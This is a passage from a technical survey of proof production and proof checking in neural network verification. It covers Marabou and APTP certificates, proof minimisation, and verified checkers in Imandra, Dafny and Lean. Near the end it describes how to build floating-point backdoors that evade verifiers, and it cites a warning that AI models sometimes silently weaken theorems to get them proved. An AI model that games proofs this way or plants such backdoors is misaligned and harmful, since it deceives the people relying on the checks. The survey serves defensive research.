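APTPchecker is only about 800 lines of Python. Duong and colleagues tested a simplified version of its main algorithm with CrossHair, a tool that explores the possible paths through a program. This version was about 100 lines long, left out the optimisations and used a simple sum in place of Gurobi. CrossHair confirmed the required behaviour on 58 paths before it ran out of time.

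The line count is misleading, though, because Gurobi does most of the checking. The checker's correctness proof assumes that the solver is correct, but the checker relies on Gurobi's "infeasible" answers, which can be wrong. Since APTPchecker gives Gurobi an encoding similar to MIPVerify's, it could miss the same hidden backdoor.

APTP therefore protects well against bugs in a verifier's own code but much less well against numerical errors. Duong and colleagues suggest running several solvers, which would help if the solvers' errors are independent.

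### Why the proofs get so large

An APTP proof has one entry per leaf of the search tree, and a Marabou proof has at least one per leaf, so both grow with the tree. A tree that splits on 20 ReLUs along every path has about a million leaves, and one that splits on 30 has about a billion. *Learning to Split* (2025) explains that verifiers avoid many splits by tightening bounds until a ReLU's phase is fixed. Some long proofs are probably unavoidable, but many are longer than necessary.

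### Removing lemmas that nothing depends on

Marabou's proofs also contain lemmas, which record the bounds it derived from ReLUs. Marabou stores each lemma immediately, even though the final contradiction may not depend on it. In *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification*, Isac and colleagues describe three ways to find the lemmas that Marabou can delete.

Dependency analysis begins when Marabou refutes a leaf. The leaf's certificate relies on one bound for each variable in the combined equation. The algorithm marks the lemmas that supplied those bounds, then repeats the analysis for the multipliers of each marked lemma. Once Marabou finishes a branch, it deletes any unmarked lemmas it learned there.

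Dependency minimisation goes further by using the slack in a contradiction. Suppose the largest possible value of the equation's left-hand side is −2. Any value below 0 is enough for a contradiction, so the slack is 2. Three lemmas lowered the largest value by 0.3, 0.9 and 1.5. The algorithm removes the lemmas with the smallest effects first, as long as their total effect fits within the slack. Here it removes the first two, which raises the largest value to −0.8, and keeps the third. In the active case of Property A from the last section, the only lemma lowered the largest value by 1 and the slack was 0.5, so the algorithm must keep that lemma.

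The published pseudocode also removes a lemma when the total effect equals the slack exactly. In a leaf, the largest value would then be 0, which is not a contradiction. A checker should reject such a leaf, so this error could make a valid proof invalid but could not get a false proof accepted.

The global version considers lemmas with many dependencies first, because removing one of them may make several others unnecessary. Both versions of minimisation skip lemmas that another part of the proof already uses, because spending slack on them would not remove them from the proof.

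The global version gave these average results:

| Benchmark | Lists of multipliers before | Lists after | Change in checking time | Change in solving time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 302,021 | 53,145 | −88% | +8% |
| Cersyve (control systems) | 163,592 | 51,493 | −80% | +20% |
| CORA (handwritten digits) | 49,202 | 11,550 | −78% | +10% |
| MaxLeaky (wine types) | 55,343 | 34,847 | −29% | −1% |
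| Robot navigation | 25,550 | 8,027 | −66% | +7% |
| safeNLP (language) | 55,067 | 10,063 | −84% | +8% |

The proofs shrank by 37% to 82%. By the estimate in the last section, an average ACAS Xu proof would shrink from about 1.5 gigabytes to about 0.26.

Dependency analysis alone made the ACAS Xu proofs 80.4% smaller, compared with 82.4% for the global version. It also solved more of the queries, raising the number of unsat answers from 82 to 107 and eliminating all 57 memory failures. The global version answered unsat on 96 queries and still ran out of memory on 20. On the CORA queries, solving and checking together took 2,911 seconds on average without minimisation, 1,771 with the global version and 1,719 with dependency analysis alone. The global version's extra minimisation seems worthwhile mainly when users need to store proofs or check them many times.

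All three methods leave the tree of cases unchanged, so if a query needs a million leaves, its proof will still contain a million certificates.

### Proving a smaller network instead

One way to get a smaller tree is to verify a smaller network. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (Elboher, Isac and colleagues, 2025) proposes a proof in two parts. The first proves that the small network has no counterexample. The second proves that the small network's possible outputs always include the original network's output. Together they prove that the original has no counterexample either.

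The method works as follows:

1. Merge neurons to create a small network.
2. Run any verifier on it, without producing a proof.
3. If the verifier finds a counterexample, run it through the original network. If it is real, answer sat.
4. If the verifier answers unsat, produce both parts of the proof and stop.
5. If the counterexample was not real, or one part of the proof failed, restore some of the detail and return to step 2.

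Elboher and colleagues use CORA to merge neurons and Marabou to produce the proof about the small network. CORA finds neurons with similar bounds and replaces their combined effect on the next layer with an interval. In the paper's example, two hidden neurons are always 0 and a third lies between 0.09 and 0.11. Their weights to the output are 1, 1 and −5, so together they contribute between −0.55 and −0.45. CORA can delete all three neurons and give the output a bias that may take any value in this interval. Marabou can handle such a bias as two inequalities or as an extra input.

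A program checks that the small network covers the original by comparing the remaining weights with the original ones and recomputing the interval for each layer. The check doesn't depend on how CORA chose the neurons, and the program could use exact arithmetic.

The example also contains an error that shows why this check matters. When Elboher and colleagues write the output bias as an extra input for Marabou, they give its range as −0.05 to 0.45, which doesn't overlap with the correct interval. The small network could then never produce the original's output on the same input, so a valid proof about the small network would prove nothing about the original. A checker that recomputed the interval would catch the mistake.

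Elboher and colleagues have not yet implemented or evaluated this design. They expect smaller proofs because the small network has fewer neurons to split on. But the wide intervals allow behaviour that the original network doesn't have, so some properties that hold for the original will fail on the small network. If the method has to restore most of the neurons before the proof succeeds, it will have run the verifier several times and saved little.

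### Networks that need no real numbers

Proofs are easier to check for binarised networks, in which every neuron outputs 0 or 1, every weight is 1 or −1, and every bias is a whole number. Such a network can be written entirely in logic, so rounding doesn't affect the network or the proof.

Each neuron outputs 1 exactly when at least k of its input conditions hold. SAT solvers normally work with clauses, but translating these counting rules can produce millions of clauses for a network with only a few hundred neurons. An earlier solver by Jia and Rinard avoided this by reasoning about the counting rules directly. However, the standard proof format could not express this reasoning, so nobody could check the solver's unsat answers.

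*Efficient Certified Reasoning for Binarized Neural Networks* (Yang, Tan and colleagues, 2025) added the counting rules to a SAT solver, its proof format and a formally verified checker. Suppose a neuron outputs 1 if at least two of the conditions "x₁", "not x₂" and "x₃" hold. If the output is 0, at most one condition can hold, so x₁ and x₃ can't both be true. The solver records this conclusion and the neuron it came from, and the checker confirms the conclusion by counting.

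On a set of robustness queries, this method produced checked proofs for 99% of the unsat answers, compared with 62% for the best earlier method. It was also nine times as fast as earlier certified approaches. Yang and colleagues also certified estimates of how many counterexamples a network has, which is useful because most trained networks have some. They answered 86% of these counting queries with full certification, up from 4% with the earlier method.

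The checker also found a bug in the new solver during development. SAT solvers save time by revisiting a constraint only when certain variables change, and the new solver did this incorrectly for the counting rules. The researchers fixed the bug before publishing.

These results don't apply to ordinary ReLU networks, whose proofs need arithmetic on real numbers. A developer who wants proofs of this quality has to train a binarised network from the start and accept any loss of accuracy.

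### Exact certificates for every leaf

In two papers from December 2025, Chandrasekhar Gokavarapu proposed replacing Gurobi's "infeasible" answer in ReLU network verification with a certificate that a simple program can check. The verifier can search in floating-point arithmetic, but it has to export its multipliers as fractions so that the checker can multiply and add them exactly.

*Proof-Carrying PWL Verification for ReLU Networks* (Gokavarapu, 2025) extends certificates to prove bounds as well as contradictions. In the small network, for example, multipliers of 1 for the two triangle constraints certify the bound a₁ + a₂ ≤ 1. Marabou's checker doesn't accept triangle constraints, so these certificates would cover more of what fast verifiers do.

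The paper also proves that a contradiction among constraints on d variables has a certificate with at most d + 1 nonzero multipliers, however many constraints the verifier adds. An ACAS Xu query has roughly 600 variables if we count the input and output of every ReLU. Marabou's lists already have about 600 entries, so the theorem wouldn't shorten them much. It would help more with a verifier that adds thousands of cutting planes.

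The companion paper, *Incremental Certificate Learning for Hybrid Neural Network Verification*, places these certificates at the leaves of a search tree and adds a rule for combining them. For example, if an output is at most 0 in one half of the input range and at most 1 in the other, it is at most 1 over the whole range, and the verifier can reuse this bound elsewhere.

Both papers illustrate their methods with small examples worked by hand. The companion paper explicitly makes no performance claims and comes with no software, so the computing resources these certificates would need on a real network are unknown. The certificates would probably also need larger trees than APTP. Gurobi can refute a leaf with hundreds of open phases by branching internally, but a single list of multipliers can refute a leaf only if its linear constraints already contradict each other. Otherwise, the verifier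 has to keep splitting.

### Proofs in the competition

VNN-COMP did not require proofs in 2026, but its organisers want to make them mandatory for unsat answers in the longer term. Verifiers aren't ready for such a rule yet. α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT have produced APTP proofs only in research experiments on fairly simple ReLU networks, while the competition also includes vision transformers and other networks that none of these formats cover. A strict rule would therefore take points away from many correct answers. Checking proofs for α,β-CROWN's 1,982 accepted unsat answers from the 2026 regular track could also take up to 550 hours on one machine, at up to 1,000 seconds per proof. The organisers could start with a few ReLU benchmarks and award extra points for proofs that pass, which would give developers a reason to support a common format before it becomes compulsory.

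## Checkers and verifiers that are themselves proved correct

When a verifier has to give a proof with every unsat answer, users have to trust the checker instead of the verifier. Marabou's first checker was a C++ program that used floating-point numbers, and APTPchecker relies on Gurobi's "infeasible" answers. A bug in either could let a false proof through, and adding a second checker to check the first would only mean having to trust the second. A good place to end this chain is a theorem prover, a program that accepts a mathematical argument only if every step follows from fixed rules.

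Researchers have proved the correctness of a checker, the rules that verifiers use to bound neurons, and verifiers much simpler than α,β-CROWN. Proving a fast verifier correct would be the most direct solution, but Desmartin, Isac and colleagues, in *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification in Imandra*, consider this close to infeasible for a mature verifier like Marabou, a complex library for several platforms.

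### Marabou's checker with exact fractions

Desmartin and colleagues rewrote Marabou's checker in Imandra, which is both a theorem prover and a programming language based on OCaml. Their proof therefore covers the program that runs rather than a simplified model of it.

Imandra stores numbers as fractions with as many digits as necessary, so addition and multiplication never round. Converting from floating point loses nothing, because every floating-point number is a fraction. The 64-bit number closest to 0.1, for example, is exactly 3,602,879,701,896,397 / 36,028,797,018,963,968.

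The checker has to decide whether the largest possible value at a leaf is below 0. If rounding loses a term of the sum, as with the hidden switch that fooled MIPVerify, a positive value can look negative, and the checker accepts a leaf that contains no contradiction. Exact arithmetic prevents this, but the numbers get longer as the calculation goes on. The product of two 53-bit numbers can have 106 bits, and software needs many steps for a multiplication that a processor does in one step for ordinary floating-point numbers.

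The main theorem states that if the checker accepts a proof tree, no values satisfy the equations, bounds and ReLU constraints at its root. The argument has four parts:

1. **Leaves.** By Farkas' lemma, a certificate that passes the check rules out every solution of the leaf's equations and bounds.
2. **Translation.** The argument about leaves concerns a list of polynomials, while Marabou supplies a table of equations and two lists of bounds. Any solution of Marabou's version also solves the polynomials, so if the polynomials have no solution, neither does Marabou's version.
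3. **Splits.** Every ReLU is either inactive or active, so every solution of a case satisfies the bounds of at least one of its two branches.
4. **The whole tree.** If neither branch has a solution, the case above them has none either. Applying this repeatedly from the leaves upwards reaches the root.

The first part needs only half of Farkas' lemma, because checking a certificate doesn't require a proof that one always exists. The Imandra proof of this half, including its supporting lemmas, is nearly 200 lines long.

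The theorem doesn't yet cover the bounds that Marabou derives from a ReLU and records as lemmas. Desmartin and colleagues have programmed the rules for these lemmas in Imandra but haven't proved them sound, so they turned lemmas off in Marabou for their experiments. Without lemmas, Marabou may need more splits. For example, the earlier proof of Property A had two leaves and one lemma, and without the lemma Marabou may have to split on the second ReLU as well. Desmartin and colleagues call lemmas key to scaling to larger queries.

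### What the exact checker costs

An earlier version of the checker, which Desmartin, Isac and colleagues (2023) describe in *Towards a Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification*, could run in four modes. It stored vectors either as plain lists, which are easier to reason about, or as search trees, which skip zeros. It could also either check each lemma or accept it unchecked. On proofs for five ACAS Xu queries, the modes compare with the C++ checker as follows:

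| Vectors stored as | Lemmas | Times slower than C++ | Longest check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lists | Checked | 121 to 180 | 37 minutes |
| Lists | Accepted unchecked | 23 to 37 | 7 minutes |
| Search trees | Checked | 155 to 4,780 | 3.4 hours |
| Search trees | Accepted unchecked | 2 to 20 | 50 seconds |

The fastest mode accepts lemmas unchecked, whereas the C++ checker did check them, so the comparison makes this mode look better than it is. Skipping the check also removes most of the protection against wrong answers. For example, property C, a₁ ≤ 0.5, is false for the small network, but a proof with the false lemma a₁ ≤ 0.4 would pass in this mode because the lemma rules out every value of a₁ above 0.5.

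The test of the newer version used 276 proofs about a collision-avoidance network with 137 ReLUs and 180 about a robot controller with 32. Both checkers accepted all of them, so the test had no false proof to catch. Marabou took an average of 5.4 seconds to solve a collision-avoidance query and 5.6 to solve a robot query. The Imandra checker then took 24.6 and 26.7 seconds to check the proofs, hence the paper's figure of a 4.56- to 4.76-fold slowdown. The C++ checker took only 0.003 and 0.03 seconds, so the Imandra checker took roughly 8,000 and 900 times as long.

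The test also left out every proof of 5 megabytes or more. By the earlier estimate, an average ACAS Xu proof is about 1.5 gigabytes before minimisation, so the proofs that most need a reliable checker are far larger than any this one has handled. Desmartin and colleagues blame the exact arithmetic and the use of lists, and expect better data structures to help.

### Proving a bounding rule once for all networks

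The Imandra checker must check each proof separately, and it can't check the triangle relaxation that fast verifiers use. Researchers at the University of Illinois prove such a relaxation correct in advance for all networks. They write bounding rules in their own language, *ConstraintFlow*, which needs tens of lines where existing libraries need thousands. *Automated Verification of Soundness of DNN Certifiers* (Singh, Sarita and colleagues, 2025) defines the language precisely and presents ProveSound, which checks the rules automatically.

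DeepPoly, their main example, keeps four bounds on each neuron: a lowest and a highest number, and a linear expression below and above the neuron's value. If a ReLU's input z lies between l and u, the rule for its output is

- if l > 0, copy the number bounds and use z itself as both linear bounds
- if u < 0, set all four bounds to 0
- otherwise, use the numbers 0 and u, and the expressions 0 and u(z − l)/(u − l).

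The last expression is the top of the triangle from the small network. To prove that it is never below the ReLU's output when l < 0 < u, consider both signs of z. If z is negative, the output is 0 and the expression is at least 0, because z ≥ l. If z is positive, the output is z, and the expression exceeds it by

u(z − l)/(u − l) − z = −l(u − z)/(u − l),

which is at least 0 because l is negative and z is at most u.

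ProveSound checks the rule automatically, using Z3, an SMT solver, to search for values of l, u and z that break it. If none exist, the rule is sound. If the rule had a wrong sign, the expression would be u(z + l)/(u − l). For l = −1 and u = 1 this is (z − 1)/2, which is 0 at z = 1 although the ReLU outputs 1, so Z3 would return a counterexample. The formula contains no weights or layers, so one proof covers every ReLU in every network.

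Weighted sums are harder because DeepPoly, like α,β-CROWN, works backwards through the layers, replacing neurons with their linear bounds, and the number of layers is unknown when ProveSound checks a rule. The rule therefore includes a condition that every replacement must preserve, such as "the expression stays below the neuron's value". If one replacement preserves it, any number of replacements will. ProveSound also represents only the neurons a rule uses, because describing a whole network of 10,000 neurons with every possible connection would take about 100 million edges, far too many for Z3.

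These proofs don't cover separately written code, so a proof of the correct pooling rule would not have removed the average-pooling bug from auto_LiRPA. Singh and colleagues explain that such libraries are too large and intricate to verify directly. A compiler can now turn ConstraintFlow rules into executable programs, so the rules no longer need to be coded by hand, but the compiler must then be trusted.

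### Rules proposed by language models

A new activation function needs a new rule, and experts have usually had to find it. In *Cost-Driven Synthesis of Sound Abstract Interpreters*, Gu, Singh and Singh (2025) use a language model to generate candidate rules and ProveSound to determine whether to accept them.

One of their examples is HardSigmoid, which is 0 up to −3, rises in a straight line to 1 at 3, and stays there. The ReLU rule uses the straight line between the function's values at the two ends of the input range as an upper bound, but this doesn't work for HardSigmoid. For inputs between −2 and 4, the line rises from 1/6 to 1 and is only at 31/36 when the input is 3, where the function has already reached 1. Gu and colleagues knew of no DeepPoly rule for HardSigmoid that was sound for all inputs, so it is unlikely that a model could simply reproduce an existing one.

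Their program prompts the model for several candidate rules at a time. A parser looks for errors such as missing brackets or undefined names, and a second model tries to repair them. ProveSound then tests every candidate that passes. If none is sound, a cost function measures how badly each one fails, and the program puts the best candidate and its counterexamples into the next prompt. A sound rule has a cost of 0. The program stops when it finds a sound rule or reaches a limit on attempts. With the open-weight model Llama 4 Maverick and two example rules in the prompt, the program found a sound rule for HardSigmoid.

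The language model doesn't have to be reliable, since ProveSound should reject wrong rules. But a sound rule can still be too imprecise to be useful. For example, bounds of 0 and 1 are always true for HardSigmoid but prove almost nothing, so precision needs a separate test. Gu and colleagues report that their rules match hand-written ones for common functions.

### A robustness certifier proved in Dafny

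In *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025) proved the code of a complete tool correct, from the weights to the answer. They estimate that proving a program takes about ten times as much effort as writing it, so they chose a method with very little code.

The method calculates a Lipschitz bound, a limit on how quickly the difference between two of the network's scores can change as the input moves. If the winning label leads every other label by more than ε times the relevant bound, no input within distance ε can change the winning label. This is straight-line distance, whereas most of the competition's robustness queries use a box. For an image with 784 pixels, a box with ε = 0.3 reaches points at a straight-line distance of 8.4, so a guarantee for distance 0.3 is much weaker than one for the box.

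A layer's operator norm is the largest factor by which it can stretch the distance between two inputs. A ReLU never increases distances, so the product of the layers' norms is a valid upper bound on the Lipschitz constant of the whole network. Suppose the small network has two labels with scores a₁ and a₂. Its first layer turns x into x and −x, which stretches distances by √2, and subtracting the two scores can stretch them by √2 again, so the bound is 2. The true Lipschitz constant is only 1, because a₁ − a₂ = x. At x = 0.5 the first label leads by 0.5, so the certifier would accept only ε below 0.25, although the label doesn't change until x reaches 0, a distance of 0.5.

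The design follows a certifier by Leino and colleagues, in which Tobler and colleagues found two bugs besides a flaw due to rounding:

- To avoid dividing by 0, the code added 10⁻⁹ to the length of a vector, which made its Lipschitz bounds too small for layers with small weights. Tobler and colleagues repeatedly halved the weights of one layer of an MNIST classifier and doubled those of the next, which leaves the network's behaviour essentially unchanged. The certifier then reported that 98.42% of the test images were correctly labelled and robust at ε = 1.58. Attacks found adversarial examples for 8,682 of the 10,000 images.
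- If all the scores were equal, the code certified the result for every ε, although such an input lies exactly on the boundary between labels.

The original method also estimates operator norms from below, so its estimates can be too small even without bugs. The new certifier uses Gram iteration, which approaches the norms from above. It replaces a matrix M with MᵀM several times, takes the square root of the sum of the squared entries, and then takes one more square root for each replacement. For the 2 × 2 identity matrix, whose norm is 1, this gives 1.414 with no replacements, 1.189 with one, 1.091 with two and 1.0002 with eleven. Every value is a valid upper bound, so stopping early only makes the result looser.

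Tobler and colleagues wrote the certifier in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier. The programmer states what each procedure must guarantee, and Dafny accepts the code only if it can prove the guarantee. The top-level guarantee is that if the certifier returns yes, every input within distance ε of the original input gets the same label. The code computes with exact fractions. To keep the number of digits in these fractions from growing, it truncates each matrix entry to 16 decimal places and adds an upper limit on the resulting error to the bound. The proof assumes three textbook facts about vectors and matrices, including the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality.

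On a 2021 laptop, the certifier gave these results for networks trained to have small Lipschitz bounds:

| Dataset | Hidden neurons | ε | Time to compute the bounds | Certified robust | Correct and certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1,024 | 0.3 | 17 minutes | 95.74% | 95.40% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 1,664 | 0.25 | 20 minutes | 83.65% | 79.54% |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,536 | 0.141 | 19 hours | 46.12% | 35.95% |

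The certifier computes the bounds once per network and then takes about 8 milliseconds per input. It certified at most 0.3 percentage points fewer images than Leino and colleagues' unproved program. A bigger limitation is that it supports only fully connected ReLU networks without biases. The best unproved method for CIFAR-10 uses more advanced networks and certifies 78.1% of images at the same ε.

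It is also incomplete. When it cannot certify an input, it cannot split the query into cases or search for a counterexample, so a user with an ordinary network and a loose Lipschitz bound would learn very little.

### TorchLean

*TorchLean* (George, Cruden and colleagues, 2026) is a more ambitious attempt to put the network and its verification in one theorem prover, Lean. A user defines a network in a style similar to PyTorch. The program that runs the network and the program that computes bounds on its neurons then use the same graph of operations, with one mathematical definition for each operation. This is meant to prevent mismatches like the one over the stride in average pooling.

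George and colleagues distinguish between claims proved in Lean, results checked by a program written in Lean, and external software that the user has to trust. The main proved result about verification is that, for interval arithmetic on a supported set of operations, every neuron's value lies within its computed interval if the input lies in its box. The proof goes through the graph in order, showing that correct bounds on an operation's inputs give correct bounds on its output.

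TorchLean's support for tighter bounds is less complete. It has a basic version of CROWN's linear bounds, but its developers are still working on α,β-CROWN's full optimisation and branch-and-bound search. In the meantime, another program can find good values of α and export them with its bounds, and the Lean checker recalculates each step. The checker accepts a fixed ReLU phase only if the interval bounds already imply it, so it apparently can't check a case in which α,β-CROWN assumed a phase in order to split. The branch-and-bound certificates the paper describes divide the input box instead.

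On 30 MNIST queries in the competition's format, the results were:

| Method | Where it ran | Proved | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interval arithmetic | Lean | 0 | 6.1 s |
| CROWN | Lean | 6 | 22.6 s |
| CROWN with imported α | Lean | 6 | 14.2 s |
| α-CROWN | External program, ordinary processor | 13 | 8.4 s |
| α-CROWN | External program, graphics processor | 13 | 7.7 s |

The method with the strongest proof behind it therefore settled none of the queries. The external program's 13 answers aren't verified until the Lean checker has replayed them.

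The arithmetic is another weak point. For this test, TorchLean used Lean's ordinary 64-bit floating-point numbers, which Lean's logic can't reason about, so the soundness theorem doesn't by itself rule out a rounding error in these runs. TorchLean also has a bit-by-bit model of 32-bit arithmetic that Lean can reason about, but it is extremely slow. One small step in the design of a neural controller took about 1,212 seconds in this model, roughly 80,000 times as long as the 0.015 seconds it took in PyTorch.

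### What still has to be trusted

None of these projects removes trust altogether. They replace a large amount of specialised code with a smaller trusted base, and each leaves different parts in it:

| Software | What the proof covers | Arithmetic in the proof | What a user still has to trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marabou's C++ checker | Nothing | None | The checker, its compiler, and Marabou's parser and preprocessing |
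| Imandra checker | Proof trees without lemmas | Exact fractions | Imandra, the OCaml compiler and its library for long numbers, the code that reads the proof file, and Marabou's parser and preprocessing |
| ProveSound | Bounding rules | Real numbers | ProveSound, Z3, and all the code of any verifier that uses the rules |
| Dafny certifier | The code that computes the bounds and certifies results | Exact fractions | Dafny, its SMT solver and compiler, the three assumed facts, and the code that reads the weights and scores |
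| TorchLean | Interval bounds and some linear ones | Real numbers or modelled 32-bit numbers | Lean, the program that converts ONNX files, and, in fast runs, Lean's compiler and floating-point numbers |

The theorem provers also differ in what has to be trusted. Lean has a small kernel that checks every step, so a mistake in its automatic proof search can't produce a false theorem. Dafny and ProveSound depend on an SMT solver's unsat answers, the same kind of answer that caused the original problem. Still, their formulas are much smaller than a whole neural network, and people use the same solvers to verify many other kinds of software.

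A parser bug is probably a greater risk than a bug in the prover, which would cause a false answer only if it hid an actual mistake in the software. If Marabou reads the wrong weight from the ONNX file, that alone is enough for the Imandra checker to confirm a correct proof about the wrong network. Desmartin and colleagues plan to extend their theorem from Marabou's equations to the original query, and eventually to a language for writing specifications. TorchLean avoids conversion for networks defined in Lean, but a Python program still has to translate the competition's files.

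### Whether AI makes such proofs cheaper

Proofs about software used to take years. According to *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026), an essay by a developer of a verified compiler, the proof of the C compiler CompCert took about 3 person-years and that of the operating-system kernel seL4 about 20. In February 2026 the developer asked Claude Code, running Opus 4.6, to prove one step of the verified compiler correct. It wrote about 7,800 lines in roughly four days, whereas a comparable proof had taken the developer several months by hand. The essay also mentions that a researcher used AI assistants to complete a 39,000-line proof about the programming language Move in less than a month.

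These cases are about compilers and programming languages. Gu and colleagues did work on neural network verifiers, but they used the language model to write the rules and ProveSound to do the proving. The compiler example was also unusually favourable, because the model could follow an existing proof of a similar step. Some of the unfinished work on verifiers has a similar proof to follow too. The lemma rules that Desmartin and colleagues haven't proved are short facts about a ReLU, and their proof about splits already deals with a ReLU's two phases.

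The essay warns that models sometimes silently weaken a theorem to make it easier to prove. For example, a model might add the assumption that every lemma in a proof tree is true. Imandra would accept the weakened theorem, but the checker could still accept a false lemma. A person therefore has to read the theorem and the definitions it uses, though not the thousands of lines that prove it.

Making proofs easier to write could also lead to faster checkers. In 2023 Desmartin and colleagues concentrated their proofs on the list version of their checker because lists were easier to reason about, although search trees were faster when the checker skipped the lemmas. If an AI can redo a proof in days, developers can choose data structures for speed and prove the code again after each change.

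## Proving properties of the network as it actually runs

A proof that passes an exact checker, such as the one in Imandra, applies to a network computed with exact real numbers. The deployed program rounds the result of almost every operation, usually to a 32-bit number. It may also add the terms of a sum in a different order when it runs on another processor, uses another version of a library, or handles 64 images at once instead of one. One network file can therefore represent many slightly different functions, and the proof may not hold for the one that runs.

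### Theoretical and practical soundness

In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Attila Szász, Balázs Bánhelyi and Márk Jelasity distinguish two guarantees. A verifier is theoretically sound if its bounds contain the network's exact output despite the verifier's own rounding errors. It is practically sound if its bounds contain every output the deployed program can produce, including any that differ between runs because the order of operations changes.

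Other researchers, such as Tsao and Talbot in *Towards Continuous Constraint Programming for Sound Neural Network Verification*, use the first term more loosely, for an algorithm that is sound in theory even if its implementation is not.

Outward rounding gives theoretical soundness, but Szász and colleagues show with a sum of three numbers that it doesn't ensure practical soundness. In 64-bit arithmetic, the representable numbers just above 2⁵³ are 2 apart, so the order of the additions affects both the result and the interval:

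| Order of additions | Result in ordinary arithmetic | Interval from outward rounding |
|---|---|---|
| (2⁵³ + 1) + 1 | 2⁵³ | 2⁵³ to 2⁵³ + 4 |
| (1 + 1) + 2⁵³ | 2⁵³ + 2 | exactly 2⁵³ + 2 |

The exact sum is 2⁵³ + 2, and both intervals contain it. But if the verifier adds the two 1s first and the deployed program starts with 2⁵³, the program's result lies outside the verifier's interval.

Using higher precision in the verifier can make this problem worse. A 32-bit network computes 16,777,216 + 1 − 16,777,216 as 0. A verifier that rounds outward in 32-bit arithmetic gets the interval from 0 to 2, which contains that result. In 64-bit arithmetic, the same verifier gets exactly 1, which is correct for the exact network but excludes the 0 that the deployed network computes.

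### Backdoors triggered by the environment

Szász and colleagues built such sums into networks as detectors. The sum 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ detects precision, and a similar sum with 2⁵³ detects the order of operations, which can differ between a CPU and a graphics processor. The detector's output then switches the network's hidden behaviour on or off.

Suppose D is the output of the precision detector and the property requires F = D − 0.5 to be positive. In real numbers, F is 0.5 for every input, so unsat is the correct answer and an exact checker would accept a proof of it. In a 32-bit program, F is −0.5 for every input, which violates the property. Exact arithmetic would have exposed the backdoor that fooled MIPVerify, but it would not reveal this violation.

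Testing on the deployment hardware would reveal a fault this crude. An attacker could hide it from such tests by combining the detector with a trigger in the input, such as a small pattern of pixels. A supplier could then submit a network that behaves well on the certifier's CPU but has a working backdoor on the customer's graphics processor.

Szász and colleagues found that every verifier they tested was vulnerable to such attacks, and concluded that no existing verifier was floating-point sound. In their view, the main problem is that a network has to be verified together with its deployment environment.

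They also argue that practical soundness is computationally much harder to achieve. One reason to expect this is the number of possible orders of addition. Three numbers can be added in three essentially different ways, but ten can be added in more than 34 million, and a neuron in an image classifier often adds hundreds. To find the exact range of a network's possible outputs, a verifier would have to consider the worst combination of orders across all neurons. A looser bound that covers every order at once takes much less computation, and most of the remedies below use one.

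### What PyRAT and GPUPoly guarantee

PyRAT guarantees theoretical soundness. *Neural Network Verification with PyRAT* (Lemesle, Lehmann and Le Gall, 2024) defines the network's operations over real numbers and describes the tool as sound with respect to real arithmetic. PyRAT achieves this with outward rounding in a sound mode, which works only on CPUs and which users can switch off for faster analysis.

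At the 2026 competition, PyRAT ran on a machine with a GPU. According to its team's description, which Ladner and colleagues reproduce, PyRAT uses fast GPU computation on larger ReLU networks, so some of its 1,586 accepted unsat answers probably lack the rounding guarantee.

Outward rounding can also make the verifier's bounds hold for the deployed program if the verifier performs the same operations, in the same order and precision. At each step, rounding to nearest then can't give a result outside the verifier's bounds. But this works only for plain interval arithmetic, whose bounds are usually too loose to prove much. PyRAT's more precise analyses use zonotopes, shapes that record which inputs each neuron depends on, so that x − x comes out as 0. These analyses simplify terms that the deployed program computes and rounds separately, so their operations no longer match the program's.

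GPUPoly's developers therefore add an allowance for the network's own rounding. Their presentation *Scaling Polyhedral Neural Network* states that GPUPoly's certificates cover rounding both in its own computations and during the network's inference. According to Murray, who examined the code, GPUPoly moves both ends of every product outward to the next representable number, then adds the products with outward rounding. The developers say that this covers any order of additions, and Murray assumes it does.

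The sum from the table is a reason to doubt it. The extra step lowers the bound enough to include 2⁵³ when the sum has two 1s, but not when it has four. If GPUPoly adds the four 1s first, its lower bound is 2⁵³ + 2, while a program that starts with 2⁵³ and adds the 1s one at a time still returns 2⁵³. Ordinary networks don't contain such numbers, but an attacker's network could.

### How far one dot product can be off

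A safer allowance comes from a standard result in numerical analysis. Each neuron computes a dot product, w₁z₁ + … + wₙzₙ, where the w are weights and the z are the previous layer's values. Each term goes through one multiplication and at most n − 1 additions, whatever the order. Every one of these operations multiplies it by a factor between 1 − u and 1 + u, where u is 2⁻²⁴ for 32-bit numbers. The total error is therefore at most

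γₙ(|w₁z₁| + … + |wₙzₙ|), where γₙ = (1 + u)ⁿ − 1.

A further, extremely small term covers products too close to 0 for the usual precision.

For an image with 784 pixels, suppose that the absolute values of the products add up to 20. The largest possible error depends heavily on the number format:

| Format | u | γ₇₈₄ | Largest possible error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 2⁻¹¹ | 0.47 | 9.3 |
| 32-bit | 2⁻²⁴ | 0.000047 | 0.00093 |
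| 64-bit | 2⁻⁵³ | 8.7 × 10⁻¹⁴ | 1.7 × 10⁻¹² |

The error depends on the size of the individual terms, even if they cancel. For 16,777,216 + 1 − 16,777,216 in 32-bit arithmetic, the absolute values add up to 33,554,433 and γ₃ is about 0.00000018, so the error can be up to about 6. The exact sum is 1, so the computed result lies between −5 and 7. That range includes the 0 that the program returns, and it is too wide for a verifier using it to prove that F = D − 0.5 > 0.

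### Adding up the errors across layers

Murray uses this bound to extend the Lipschitz method of Tobler and colleagues, whose certifier is proved correct for exact arithmetic. For each layer, the new certifier computes a limit on how far the rounded values can be from the exact ones. If the limit for the previous layer is D, the limit for the next is

αD + β,

where α is slightly more than the layer's operator norm, the largest factor by which the layer can stretch a distance, and β is the largest rounding error that the layer itself can add. For example, with D = 0.001, α = 1.5 and β = 0.0005, the new limit is 0.002.

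Calculating β requires a limit on the size of the values that enter the layer. The certifier gets this limit from the length of the input vector, the perturbation size ε, and the norms and biases of the earlier layers. Before using a layer's error bound, it also checks that the layer can't overflow, because the bound doesn't apply if a result exceeds the largest representable number and becomes infinite.

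The final test compares these errors with the lead of the winning label. For every other label, the certifier requires

computed lead − Lε − (E₁ + E₂) > 0,

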